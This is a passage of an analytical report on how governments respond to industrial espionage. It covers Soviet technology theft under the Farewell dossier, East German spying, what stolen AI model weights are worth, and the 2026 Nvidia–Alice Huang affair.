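This seems to conflict with the finding that spying on allies is riskier, but the serious cases between allies and friends mostly involved leaders' communications, a death or a notorious mole. Intelligence services could evidently handle industrial spying between allies privately.

The file gives less support to the idea that host governments are simply harsher on Russia. Five of Russia's 23 cases were serious, compared with three of China's 53. But four of the serious Russian cases were two poisonings, a cyberattack on Estonia and interference in an American election. Only the fifth, the Hanssen case, was plain espionage.

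### What the sample leaves out

Taylor could use only public cases, and he says that governments often settle exposures behind closed doors or ignore them. If most hidden cases were mild, the true share of serious consequences is below 15%. But the hidden cases would also include quiet expulsions, which would appear in Taylor's data, if at all, as part of a case classed as negligible. He describes his collection as a sample meant to inform judgement and does not claim that it is complete, so its percentages describe the cases he found rather than the odds for a future operation.

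The mix of countries also makes the overall response look milder. Ten of the 53 Chinese entries concern Taiwan, which has no Chinese embassy to expel anyone from. Many others concern the United States, which Taylor thinks has been unusually tolerant of foreign spying. He sees a firmer American response to China since 2014, especially to hacking, and all three significant Chinese cases date from that period. The older tolerance continued for human spies. In 2019 American courts sentenced two former CIA officers, Jerry Chun Shing Lee and Kevin Mallory, to 19 and 20 years for working with Chinese intelligence, and Taylor found no specific American action against China over either man.

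The study's strongest result is also the one most vulnerable to hindsight bias. Taylor rated the operations himself, knowing how each case had turned out, and he admits that an observer is more likely to call an operation egregious if a major quarrel followed. This hardly matters for killings, which anyone would rate highly, but it matters more for espionage without violence. He rated the Hanssen case as more egregious, and might not have done so if Washington had let it pass. Having other people rate descriptions of the operations that omit the consequences would show how much of the correlation remains.

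Taylor measured only relations between the two governments. His article in The Strategist notes that he did not count lost intelligence capability or danger to the people involved. The lost capability is the most important omission for judging expulsions. Using his method on Operation FOOT would show that British–Soviet trade hardly suffered but would miss the KGB agents who stopped work. His conclusion that governments "can lean into" intelligence operations is therefore too confident, at least for services that rely on official cover.

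The sample ends in April 2020, three months before the United States closed China's consulate in Houston. A closed facility is one of the markers of a critical case, so Houston might have been the first critical case in which technology theft was a stated reason. But it would have been awkward to include, because Taylor's unit of analysis is the exposed operation and Washington never identified one.

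Taylor tested his conclusions on six later cases and thinks they held up. It was not a strong test, because he picked the cases himself, and in one of them Bulgaria had brought its charges in 2019, before the original cut-off. None of the six involved stolen technology. He rated the diplomatic consequences as negligible in three cases, minor in one, and significant in the case of the Chinese balloon that crossed North America in 2023. In the sixth, an alleged Indian campaign to kill Sikh separatists, he rated them as minor for relations with the United States but critical for relations with Canada, where a man died. In October 2024 Canada expelled India's high commissioner and five other diplomats, and India expelled six Canadians. Taylor suspects that the United States reacted mildly because it needs India more than Canada does. If so, a host state's interests may explain the consequences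 better than the balance of power, the factor he originally tested.

### A larger count of recalled ambassadors

McCaffrey (2017), in *Silent Statecraft*, an undergraduate thesis at Boston College, collected more than 1,000 cases between 1794 and 2017 in which a state recalled its own ambassador. She divided them into three groups: strong political measures, backed by steps such as sanctions or by other countries' recalls; milder political signals; and recalls with no persuasive purpose. The last group, which made up 53%, includes ambassadors who left because of danger, misconduct or a change of government at home.

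Her data cannot confirm or contradict Taylor's, because a recall is the sending state's own choice and most recalls have nothing to do with espionage. The comparison is mainly useful as a warning about raw counts, since over half of the departures in her data were not meant as pressure. Some that were may have had little effect, because a government can send its ambassador back whenever it likes. An expelled intelligence officer normally cannot return, so an expulsion probably hurts the spying state more than a recall would, though neither study measures how much more.

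## The cost of expulsions set against the value of stolen technology

A spying state can put up with a diplomatic quarrel if the technology it stole is worth more to it than the people and posts it loses. Governments almost never publish estimates of either value. The best evidence comes from the Soviet Union, whose officials recorded which Western technology they had asked for, what had arrived and how much money they thought it had saved. A KGB officer passed copies of such records to France, which expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983.

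### The Farewell documents

The officer was Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in Moscow who assessed the scientific and technical material that KGB officers sent home. He had served in Paris from 1965 to 1970 and remained fond of France. In the spring of 1981 he began giving documents to the DST, France's domestic security service, which code-named him Farewell. He stopped the following February, when Soviet police arrested him for stabbing another KGB officer to death. The KGB later discovered his spying, and he was dead by the end of 1983.

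Gus Weiss writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that Vetrov photographed 4,000 documents. The documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the part of the KGB that stole technology abroad, and gave over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. Weiss worked on Ronald Reagan's National Security Council staff and read the material after French President François Mitterrand offered it to Reagan in July 1981.

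*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (US Department of Defense, 1985) describes in detail how the Soviet Union requested, collected and valued Western technology. Designers in twelve Soviet industries sent requests for Western documents and equipment to the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw the development of all Soviet weapons. The commission set a maximum price for each item it approved and assigned the request to the KGB, the GRU or another collector. One request was for technical documents on the IBM 370 computer, which Soviet engineers used as the model for their own Ryad machines. The industrial ministries then estimated the value of the material, and the commission sent the Soviet leadership a yearly report on the requests met and the rubles saved.

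The Pentagon did not name Vetrov, and its officials refused to say how they had obtained the Soviet estimates (Los Angeles Times, 1985). But that spring, French newspapers and television had shown papers from the same commission, reportedly supplied by a KGB colonel (Dobbs, 1985, *Soviets Spied on Embassy, French Say*).

France had reasons besides technology espionage for expelling the 47, who were diplomats, journalists and commercial staff, including the head of the KGB in France and the Paris bureau chief of the Soviet news agency Tass. The Christian Science Monitor's *French patience snapped by Soviet snooping on high-tech industries and military bases* reported that Soviet agents were also interested in the naval base at Toulon, and that French counterintelligence had known about the spying, and the names of diplomats involved, for at least three years. In January 1983 French officials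 had also found bugs in the teleprinters of their Moscow embassy, which had let the KGB read its messages for more than five years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985), the magazine Le Point said that the report on the bugs prompted the expulsions.

Vetrov's documents probably mattered more for making the expulsions possible than for their timing. France had held the documents for over a year when it expelled the officers, and Vetrov was already in prison, so France no longer had to protect him by letting them stay.

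Moscow did not retaliate for the French expulsions in 1983. *France Expels 4 Russians and Moscow Retaliates* (Bernstein, 1986) reports that when France expelled four Soviet diplomats in February 1986, the Soviet Union ordered four French officials out within hours. The strength of the French evidence in 1983 may explain the difference, which would fit the State Department's view that Moscow was less likely to retaliate when the evidence was hard.

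### What the Soviet Union believed it had saved

From 1976 to 1980, Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests. The ministries credited the material with saving 1.4 billion rubles in research costs, or about $2.2 billion in 1980 prices at the conversion rate the US Department of Defense used for research. The best single example was a set of documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar, which Soviet officials thought had saved their aviation and radar industries about five years and the equivalent of $55 million.

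Soviet managers had a reason to inflate such savings, because large ones made them look good. But the estimates mostly covered salaries and other running costs and left out buildings and equipment, and the Pentagon thought they were, on balance, too low. The Pentagon had its own reason to stress the losses, since it was asking for tighter export controls.

In money alone, the programme looks less profitable than people often assume. The commission budgeted about 500 million rubles a year to buy what it wanted, or 2.5 billion over the five years in which it recorded savings of 1.4 billion. It probably spent much less, because the collectors met only about a third of its requests each year, some of them partially. If it spent a third of the budget, that came to about 170 million rubles a year against average savings of 280 million, a gain of about 110 million a year before the intelligence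 officers' wages.

The time saved probably mattered more to the Soviet Union than the savings on salaries, because it could have equipment such as a better radar years sooner. The Pentagon estimated that Western material shortened or eliminated a stage of work in more than a thousand Soviet military research projects each year, saving up to two years on an advanced project and up to five on one at an early stage.

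Accounts of the programme's success rate differ. Weiss wrote that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests, while the Pentagon estimated that all collectors together met about one-third each year. Line X may have done better than the other collectors. But the Pentagon also reported that the intelligence services accounted for 60 to 70% of the requests that were met, and Weiss may have misremembered that figure as the success rate.

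The two also disagree about how much the thefts had narrowed the gap with the West. The Pentagon thought the Soviet lag in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, who later wrote that the Soviet Union was 15 years behind in computers and microelectronics. Sagdeev had seen inside Soviet laboratories, so his judgement probably deserves more weight. Both could be partly right if the stolen machines helped Soviet factories copy older Western chips but didn't help Soviet designers produce new ones.

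### What the expulsions took from Moscow

The counts of people removed in the Farewell affair also differ.

| Source | Count |
|---|---|
| US Department of Defense | 141 Soviet officials expelled from 25 countries in 1983 |
| Dobbs, citing Le Point | 148 expelled worldwide in 1983, against 34 in 1982 |
| Weiss | About 200 officers and their sources expelled or compromised |
| Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier* | 47 from France, about 150 Line X officers from other countries over the following year, and about 200 more whom the KGB withdrew itself |

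The first two counts are close. Both cover expulsions for every reason, so by Le Point's figures the Farewell documents account for at most about 114 of the expulsions in 1983, if 34 expulsions was normal for a year. Oleson's total is much higher, partly because he includes officers who left before being expelled.

If the 141 expulsions had been the whole penalty for five years of theft, each would have had to cost Moscow about 10 million rubles, or $16 million in 1980 prices, to cancel the savings. No official's salary and training cost nearly that much. But an expelled officer also stops collecting secrets, and this loss can be large. According to the commission's papers, about 8% of the stolen technical secrets were of French origin. If they accounted for the same share of the savings, French technology was saving the Soviet Union about 32 million rubles a year by 1980. Shutting down collection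 in France for three and a half years would therefore have cost Moscow about as much as it had saved from French technology in the previous five.

Nobody knows whether the shutdown lasted that long. Weiss believed that Line X in Europe collapsed and never recovered, and Oleson agrees that the expulsions "effectively neutered" it. But the State Department lists further expulsions over technology in Western Europe from 1984 to 1986, so collection there had continued or resumed. The Pentagon's figures don't show how long the shutdown lasted. Although its report came out two years after the expulsions, the Soviet records behind it seem to have come mostly from before them.

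Other collectors could also make up for the missing officers. Oleson writes that about half of Line X's material came from the Soviet Union's East European allies, chiefly East Germany and Czechoslovakia, whose officers Western security services watched less closely. The 1983 expulsions targeted Soviet officials.

*La véritable portée de l'affaire Farewell* (2009), by Eric Denécé, director of the French intelligence research centre CF2R, is more sceptical about the affair. He argues that the West had known since 1961 what Soviet technology collectors wanted, and that the consequences were "more political than operational" apart from breaking up the networks in France. In his view the main benefit was that Washington kept its trust in Paris at a time when Mitterrand had Communist ministers. Keeping an ally's trust is a good reason for a host to expel spies, but it is unrelated to the harm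 they did or the value of what they stole.

The United States tried to reduce the value of the stolen technology by sabotaging it. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that American agencies alter products on Line X's list so that they would fail later, then let Line X obtain them. Weiss claims that faulty chips reached Soviet military equipment and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, though he may have overstated the success of his own scheme. Oleson repeats the best-known claim, that altered software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline, but notes that scholars have found little contemporary evidence for it. The scheme depended on leaving the thieves in place, and the mass expulsions came more than a year after it began.

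### What stolen secrets did for East Germany

Historians often doubt that stolen technology helps an economy much. In *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (The Diplomat, 2017), Robert Farley notes that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends and that spying competes with a country's own research. Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) is the best attempt to measure the effect.

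Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson tested whether the productivity gap between East and West Germany narrowed more in industries where East Germany received more information from its informants in the West. They tracked the flow of information from 1970 to 1989 using the archives of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, whose foreign intelligence branch registered informants' reports. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

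"Industrial Espionage and Productivity" estimates that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War if East Germany had not spied on West German industry. The American Economic Association (2020) published a chart from the paper that compares the number of computers East Germany produced with the reports it received about the relevant West German industry.

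Even with the thefts, East Germany remained far behind. Citing a 2017 version of the study, ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, reports that West German productivity was 3.6 times East Germany's. Applying the 13.3% to that figure gives a ratio of about 4.2 without the spying.

The estimate varies by version. According to ITIF's summary, East German productivity would have been 10.3% lower without espionage. According to the abstract of an earlier version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the average productivity gap with West Germany would have been 9.5% larger. The published result is equivalent to a gap about 15% larger. All three figures indicate that espionage raised East German productivity, so that finding is more reliable than any particular percentage.

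ITIF also reports a return of more than 500 to 1 from a programme that cost €11 million and created €5.8 billion. The benefit is an estimate for a whole economy, and the cost looks very small for a service that ran informants across a country. Even if the true cost were twenty times as high, the return would be about 26 to 1. A French press account in the CIA's *Letter to Harold P. Lux from (Sanitized)* similarly described Soviet spying in France as cheap, with high returns.

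The study has other limits. Productivity figures for a planned economy are unreliable, because officials set the prices and managers exaggerated their output. The Stasi may also have targeted industries that the government already planned to build up, in which case some of the improvement would have happened anyway. The result held when Glitz and Meyersson allowed for several other ways technology could have crossed the border, which partly answers this objection. The figures also leave out what West German companies lost, since they measure only what East Germany gained.

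In the detailed findings, most of the gains came from a relatively small number of high-quality reports, so an average value per report or per officer can be a badly misleading guide to what a theft was worth. The gains were also largest in industries that were already close to the West German technological frontier. A state whose engineers are only a little behind can do much more with a stolen design than one that could not have built the product at all.

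Expelling diplomats could have done little to deter East Germany's spying in the West. The two German states exchanged permanent missions only in 1974, and the informants who supplied the reports worked in the West, where the police could arrest them but could not expel them as diplomats.

### Consulates and trade

The value of a consulate might also be estimated from the exports it promotes. In *The Foreign Service and Foreign Trade* (2007), Andrew Rose, an economist at Berkeley, compared the exports of 22 large exporting countries to 200 destinations. He found that exports to a country were roughly 6–10% higher for each additional consulate there, and that a first embassy had a larger effect. He allowed for other influences on trade and for the possibility that governments open consulates where they already sell a lot.

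Taken literally, this estimate implies that closing China's Houston consulate would cost China $26–44 billion a year in exports to the United States, or 6–10% of the roughly $435 billion of goods the United States imported from China in 2020. Those imports instead rose to about $505 billion in 2021. The pandemic had raised American demand for goods, so the increase does not prove that the closure was harmless, but nobody has found a loss close to the predicted size.

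Rose compared many countries at about the same time, which makes it hard to know what happens when a particular post opens or closes. Ferguson and Forslid (2019), in *Sizing Up the Impact of Embassies on Exports*, used a stronger method, following Swedish companies as Sweden opened and closed embassies and comparing them with companies in Norway, a very similar country. If Swedish exports to a country rise after Sweden opens an embassy there and Norwegian exports do not, the embassy is a likely cause. Both large and medium-sized companies responded to openings.

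This supports Rose's general claim that diplomatic posts help exporters, but the effect of opening a post is a poor guide to the effect of closing one as punishment. A new post introduces companies to customers, and the companies still know those customers after it closes. China's other consulates in the United States could also take over some of the Houston consulate's work. A government that closes a consulate as punishment is usually also in a dispute with the other country over tariffs or security, and any fall in trade may come from that dispute. Without such a dispute, trade may barely change, as Britain found after Operation FOOT.

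### The cost and shelf life of stolen model weights

The most obvious way to value a stolen AI model is by the cost of training another one. Developers seldom publish that figure. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that its 2023 model GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 study by the research institute Epoch AI, put GPT-4 at about $40 million, counting only a share of the cost of the chips because developers reuse them for other work. It found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a leading model of 2026 would cost roughly $550 million.

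The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than on the final training of released models. Someone who steals a good model's weights benefits from the experiments that produced it but does not get the results of the failed ones, and the weights do not show how to train a successor.

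The stolen model also becomes outdated quickly. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. A would-be thief can therefore get something similar for free by waiting that long. The F-18 documents, by comparison, saved Soviet designers years.

Suppose a model's advantage over open models is worth $1 billion in total and shrinks steadily to nothing over four months. A thief who gets the model running two months after its developer finished it has half the time left and starts with half the advantage, so he gets a quarter of the value, or $250 million. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind, and with that lag the same two-month delay would leave him about 70% of the value.

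The four-month figure may understate the value of some thefts. It is based on public tests, and an open model that matches a closed one on those tests can still be worse at a task a state cares about, such as finding flaws in software. Developers also keep some models to themselves for months before releasing them, so a thief inside the company might gain a longer lead than one who steals a product already on sale. A thief who keeps his access can also take each new version as it appears. The cost of training is a poor measure of what a stolen model is worth to a state that cannot buy enough advanced chips to train a leading model itself.

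### A break-even example

Setting the expected cost of a theft equal to its value gives the number of officers a host would have to expel to remove the thief's gain:

officers = value of the theft ÷ (combined chance of being caught and punished × loss per officer).

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real case. If the weights are worth $1 billion to the thief, the combined chance is 30%, and the spying state loses $5 million for each expelled officer, the host would have to expel about 670 people for the expected loss to equal the gain. That is more than the roughly 550 people the Soviet Union had in Britain in 1971, and nearly as many Russians as Europe expelled between February 2022 and October 2024.

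The loss of $5 million per officer is the least certain of the three inputs, but Soviet figures provide a rough check. In 1980 the ministries recorded savings worth $640 million from part of the technology they received. The Soviet Union had nearly 300 KGB science and technology officers abroad and about 1,500 GRU officers, all of whom collected technology as part of their work. Dividing the savings among them gives about $360,000 per officer per year, or around $1.4 million in today's money. At that rate, an expulsion that leaves a post empty for three and a half years would cost about $5 million. This estimate credits the officers with material obtained by trade officials, scientists and the East European services, but leaves out the military value of the technology and everything else the officers did.

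| Change to the illustration | Value of theft | Combined chance | Loss per officer | Officers to expel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | 30% | $5 million | About 670 |
| The model is already ageing | $250 million | 30% | $5 million | About 170 |
| The model is far ahead of any other | $5 billion | 30% | $5 million | About 3,300 |
| The host rarely catches or punishes | $1 billion | 10% | $5 million | 2,000 |
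| The host nearly always does | $1 billion | 90% | $5 million | About 220 |
| Officers are easy to replace | $1 billion | 30% | $1 million | About 3,300 |
| Officers are very hard to replace | $1 billion | 30% | $25 million | About 130 |
| All three inputs favour the host | $250 million | 90% | $25 million | About 11 |
| All three inputs favour the thief | $5 billion | 10% | $1 million | 50,000 |

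The range from 11 to 50,000 is too wide for the example to predict anything about a particular theft. It is more useful for estimating how large a theft a given expulsion would offset. With a 30% chance and $5 million per officer, expelling two officers, as is typical in a technology case, offsets a theft worth $3 million. Expelling a whole consulate the size of Houston, with about 60 staff, offsets $90 million, and an expulsion on the 1971 scale offsets about $160 million. These responses could outweigh the theft of an ordinary industrial design, but not the theft of a leading model valued at anything near its training cost, unless the model is already out of date.

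A combined chance of 30% is probably too high. In Taylor's case file, only about 7% of the exposed Chinese operations against technology led a host state to send Chinese intelligence contacts home, and counting undiscovered thefts would lower the figure. At 7%, the host would have to expel about 2,800 people for a theft worth $1 billion.

The loss per officer would also rise with the size of the expulsion. A service can replace two officers from its reserves, but after losing four hundred it may have nobody left with the right languages and training, particularly if allied governments refuse visas to the people expelled. The number of officers a host would have to expel to match the value of a large theft could therefore be lower than the example suggests. However, no host has that many foreign spies to expel, and most of the people it removed would be cooks, clerks and genuine diplomats,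 whose absence would do the spy service little harm.

### What the money leaves out

Some of the losses cannot sensibly be given a monetary value. Manfred Rotsch, who headed the planning department of a West German aircraft company, spied for the KGB for about 17 years and passed on information about the Tornado combat aircraft. Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer, supplied the KGB with information for ten years. Oleson lists both among the agents whom Vetrov's documents exposed. A service cannot buy a replacement for a source like Rotsch, because it has to find someone with the right job and a reason to betray his employer, then wait for him to be promoted. But police and courts ended both men's spying by using the names in the documents, whereas expelling their handlers would not have ended it.

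Closing a post also deprives officers of years of ordinary access, which they use to learn which companies matter and which of their employees are unhappy. Paris was one of Line X's largest posts before 1983, according to the US Department of Defense.

A state caught stealing technology may find that its scientists are no longer welcome. By 1985 the United States and its allies were screening scientific visitors from the Soviet bloc more carefully and tightening export controls. Academic and scientific collectors had met about 20% of the Soviet Union's fulfilled collection requests but supplied only about 5% of the material it considered most important, so it lost few vital secrets when these visits became harder. The damage to ordinary research may have been greater, and it fell on scientists who had stolen nothing. A country that sends many thousands of students and researchers abroad has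 more to lose from such restrictions than the Soviet Union did. The host country also loses people who would have worked in its laboratories.

The value of a theft also depends on whether the thief can use what he takes. Dobbs reported that the Soviet commission's chairman praised the spies but complained about delays in analysing their documents. The Pentagon estimated that the Soviet Union used about half of the equipment and only a fifth of the documents in its military research. Copying got harder as the originals improved, because an engineer copying a complex chip has to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master the process that made them. Copying a design also commits a country to following the original.

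Model weights are much easier to use than a radar design. A competent team with enough chips can run a stolen model within days or weeks, so the obstacles that kept the Soviets from using much of what they stole would hardly slow it down. The team would still have to steal again, or learn to train models itself, when the next version appeared.

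## What governments did when AI technology was the target

In 2020 the Dutch government expelled two Russian intelligence officers who were seeking AI among other technologies. A more prominent case arose in the United States in 2026, when the press reported that a woman with links to Chinese intelligence had had an affair with the head of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips behind leading AI models. By 4 December 2026, the press had not reported the expulsion of any Chinese diplomat over the case.

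### The Nvidia case

US rules bar Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent access to them in data centres elsewhere. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, helped found Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides such access and bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer* (Tatlow, 2026) cites company records that put Megaspeed's assets at $33 million in 2023 and nearly $3 billion a year later.

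Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is not related to Alice Huang. He told a Senate committee that they met in 2023 and had an affair from the second half of 2024 until early 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO faces ridicule and rebuke from both parties over affair scandal* (2026). In *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair*, Swan, Barnes and Haberman (2026) report that American intelligence agencies tracked her contacts for part of that time, and that she was in contact with a Chinese Ministry of State Security officer from spring 2025 into autumn 2026.

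On 30 March 2026 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, set out her ties to Chinese intelligence in a confidential memo. Its recipients included the vice president, the treasury and commerce secretaries and the CIA director, according to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*.

Advisers also warned Donald Trump at least twice, officials told Swan and colleagues. Both times he played down the concern and made clear he did not want to intervene, because he saw Jensen Huang as a valuable ally and Nvidia as essential to the economy. One warning came on 13 May, when Trump was flying to Beijing and had invited Jensen Huang to join him. Rubio spoke to the president before the Nvidia chief boarded in Alaska, according to *The Spy, the Chipmaker, and the President* (Sellers, 2026), a former intelligence officer's summary of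 New York Times reporting. Trump has said that nobody in his government told him of any such intelligence. Jensen Huang received no defensive briefing, the warning officials can give someone a foreign intelligence service may be targeting.

The New York Times later said it began to reveal the story in late October. Jensen Huang first described his dealings with Alice Huang as normal customer contact, then acknowledged an affair, and Nvidia opened an investigation. On 9 November China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation "groundless" and a smear, according to People's Daily's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026).

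He resigned on 12 November, after the newspaper reported a second affair, with a subordinate. EconoTimes' *China Tells U.S. Not to Use Nvidia Spy Allegations* (2026) reported that day that Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe national security or company secrets had been compromised. The statement is weak evidence, because the company's investigation had only just begun.

Ten days later Trump intervened and the board took him back. Officials had assured Nvidia that he was not the target of a Justice Department investigation, and the board said his return posed no risk to national security.

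### What is established and what is alleged

The allegation has weakened since it first appeared. Barnes, Mickle and colleagues, in *China’s top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, reported that the ministry had recruited Alice Huang to collect intelligence on him and possibly to influence Nvidia's policy on sales to China, citing people briefed on the intelligence behind the memo. According to Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang Had Ties to China’s Intelligence Network*, the memo did not definitively call her a spy Beijing had directed against him. On 24 November intelligence officials told congressional staff that they had no indication so far that the ministry had given her that task. They thought the ministry might have been watching her and might have sought information from her after the affair began.

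| Claim | State of the evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jensen Huang had an affair with Alice Huang | Established. He has admitted it in public testimony. |
| She was in contact with a ministry officer | Several outlets report it from unnamed officials. Washington has published no intelligence, and she has not commented. |
| The ministry recruited her to spy on him | Alleged in the first reports. Officials have since told Congress that they have no indication of it. |
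| She passed on secrets | Officials have no indication that she passed on anything of significant value, and he says he gave her nothing sensitive. |
| Her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with the ministry | Unnamed officials say so, and congressional staff heard that his ties were closer than hers. |
| Megaspeed smuggled chips into China | The FBI is investigating. The company denies it. |
| Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China | Jensen Huang says he believes so, but that Nvidia did not knowingly sell to smugglers. |

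Some American officials regard her contacts as circumstantial, because the security services often oblige Chinese business leaders to stay in touch. The objection is fair, since both a recruited agent and someone with little choice about answering an officer's calls would have such contacts. Others replied that anything she passed on, sensitive or not, was a risk given his importance to the American AI industry.

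IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang Says US Never Briefed Him on Alleged Chinese Spy* reports that a House committee has asked whether the alleged spy had access to Huang's phone and computer while he was in China. Both held unpublished company information. Huang took his own devices on such trips, while Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, took loaned ones. Republic World's *Nvidia Lawyer Contradicts CEO Jensen Huang* reports that Teter also told lawmakers she had asked for a job on Nvidia's China government relations team during the president's visit to Beijing. If so, she sought a job dealing with the Chinese government while, by the American account, she was still in touch with the ministry.

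### The response in Washington

Washington had nobody obvious to expel. Alice Huang held no diplomatic post, and nobody has said publicly who the ministry officer was or where he worked. If he met her in China or wrote to her from there, the United States could not have expelled him, just as it could not expel the Jiangsu officers whom American prosecutors charged in 2018. The administration may also have quietly asked an official to leave, as governments sometimes do.

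The US administration showed little wish for a quarrel. Sputnik's *Nvidia Affair Calls for Diligence, Work With China Continues* (2026) reported that the US ambassador to China, David Perdue, said on 11 November that the affair showed the need for diligence but would not undermine American contacts with China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the remark is consistent with the administration's other actions.

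Congress concentrated on chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called for export controls in the year-end defence bill, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said agreement on tighter limits was growing. Members are considering two bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says Alice Huang sought job*. Similar provisions had failed a year earlier. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren blaming Huang's lobbying for that failure.

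The administration also acted, mainly on the supply of chips. After the allegations became public, it announced that overseas data centres would need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries. Rubio promised an inquiry into how restricted chips had reached unauthorised buyers. The FBI had already been investigating Megaspeed and another buyer, Super Micro Computer, for more than a year. Nvidia stopped shipping its H200 chip to China, although Trump had allowed the sales the year before, and said it would make foreign cloud customers use software that shows where a chip is running.

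These steps could hurt China much more than an expulsion would. Chinese companies would lose a legal source of powerful chips and the data centres abroad that let them avoid the rules. But these losses are uncertain. Nvidia can reverse a voluntary halt, Congress had not passed the bills by early December, and Tatlow reports that hundreds of thousands of chips in Hong Kong cannot enter the mainland because the Communist Party does not want to depend on foreign suppliers.

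Tighter export controls are also poorly suited to punishing spying. They would hurt Chinese companies whether or not the ministry changed its behaviour, and a shortage would make each smuggled chip more valuable. Expelling an officer at least leaves a vacancy in the service that did the spying.

China's foreign ministry objected to the calls for tighter controls, saying Washington was using the allegations as a "pretext for imposing a technological blockade", according to CBS News' *China warns against new U.S. export controls on chips*.

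### The ministry's campaign for chips

Whatever Alice Huang's role, current and former security officials in Asia, Europe and the United States say that the ministry has been trying to get advanced chips for at least two years. The officials, who would not be named, told Buckley and Barnes of The New York Times about a working team that answers directly to the minister, Chen Yixin. They said it helps Chinese companies buy and smuggle chips that the United States and its allies restrict, and gathers intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its suppliers.

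Chen's own writing supports part of this account. The ministry had long described its work as catching spies and protecting the Communist Party. In a party journal in April 2026, Chen added the mission of overcoming foreign "blockades" on technology and advancing AI. That confirms that technology is a priority for the ministry, but Chen did not say that his officers smuggle chips. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argues that the companies around Alice Huang match this mission so closely that the ministry would be incompetent if it were not behind them. He is inferring this from motive, and smugglers with no official help would also have a motive, because the chips fetch high prices.

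The chips are valuable because China cannot yet make any as good. Voice of America's *Керівник Nvidia відповів на питання сенаторів США про свій роман* cites estimates, including some from Epoch AI, that China's best AI chips are three to five years behind American ones. China's AI models are only months behind.

Little of this work depends on diplomats. Alex Joske, who studies the Chinese security services, told Buckley and Barnes that the ministry is comfortable using businesses as cover and using people as sources without telling them whom they work for. A company director in Singapore can openly order thousands of chips, which an embassy official could not do, and expelling diplomats would not affect her.

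Research institutes can also serve as cover for espionage. In September 2026, MI5 publicly warned that a Chinese institute was paying for British academic research into AI and passing the results to the ministry, and that more than 100 academics might have helped it without knowing, according to Mint. The warning encourages scientists to be careful and deprives the ministry of one of its covers.

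### The FBI's 62 expelled spies

On 8 July 2026, FBI director Kash Patel claimed that the United States had expelled 62 Chinese spies since January. If they had been accredited diplomats, this would have been the largest publicly known removal of Chinese officials from the United States, involving about as many people as the entire Houston consulate.

The claim comes from a promotional video that Patel posted on X. Swissinfo's *EEUU «neutralizó» a 113 espías activos y expulsó a 62 efectivos chinos* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, quotes the video's narration in Spanish. According to the narration, the FBI got 62 Chinese spies expelled "in 2026 alone", neutralised 113 active spies in all, and completely destroyed Beijing's covert operations. The report includes no names, posts or dates, and no information about what the 62 were trying to obtain, so there is no public basis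 for counting any of them as a diplomat or a technology thief.

Most of the 62 people the FBI counted were probably not diplomats. When Washington expelled 60 Russian officials in 2018, it announced the decision, and Moscow expelled American diplomats in response. Sixty-two Chinese diplomats could hardly have left in the first half of 2026 without a similar exchange, especially in a year when Trump travelled to Beijing. The FBI may have counted people whom the government deported or whose visas it cancelled, such as researchers with ties to the Chinese military, who had left in large numbers in 2020. A few of the 62 may also have been officials whom Washington quietly asked to leave.

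The video also touted a 933% increase, according to Gestión's *EE.UU. “neutralizó” a 113 espías activos y expulsó a 62 efectivos chinos* (2026). If that refers to the 62 expulsions, the earlier figure was six. The rise could reflect a real change of policy, a new definition of "spy", or both.

Beijing's operations appear to have continued despite the claim that they had been destroyed. In October the FBI announced that it had seized tools that Chinese state-linked hackers had used against an American power company and other targets, and according to the American account, the ministry was still in touch with Alice Huang that autumn.

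### Chinese companies and American models

Distillation, or training one AI model on another's outputs, lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In April 2026 the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts that hid the users' identities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that three Chinese AI companies sent Claude more than 16 million prompts to improve their own products. Mint reports both accusations. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but only it can see the accounts.

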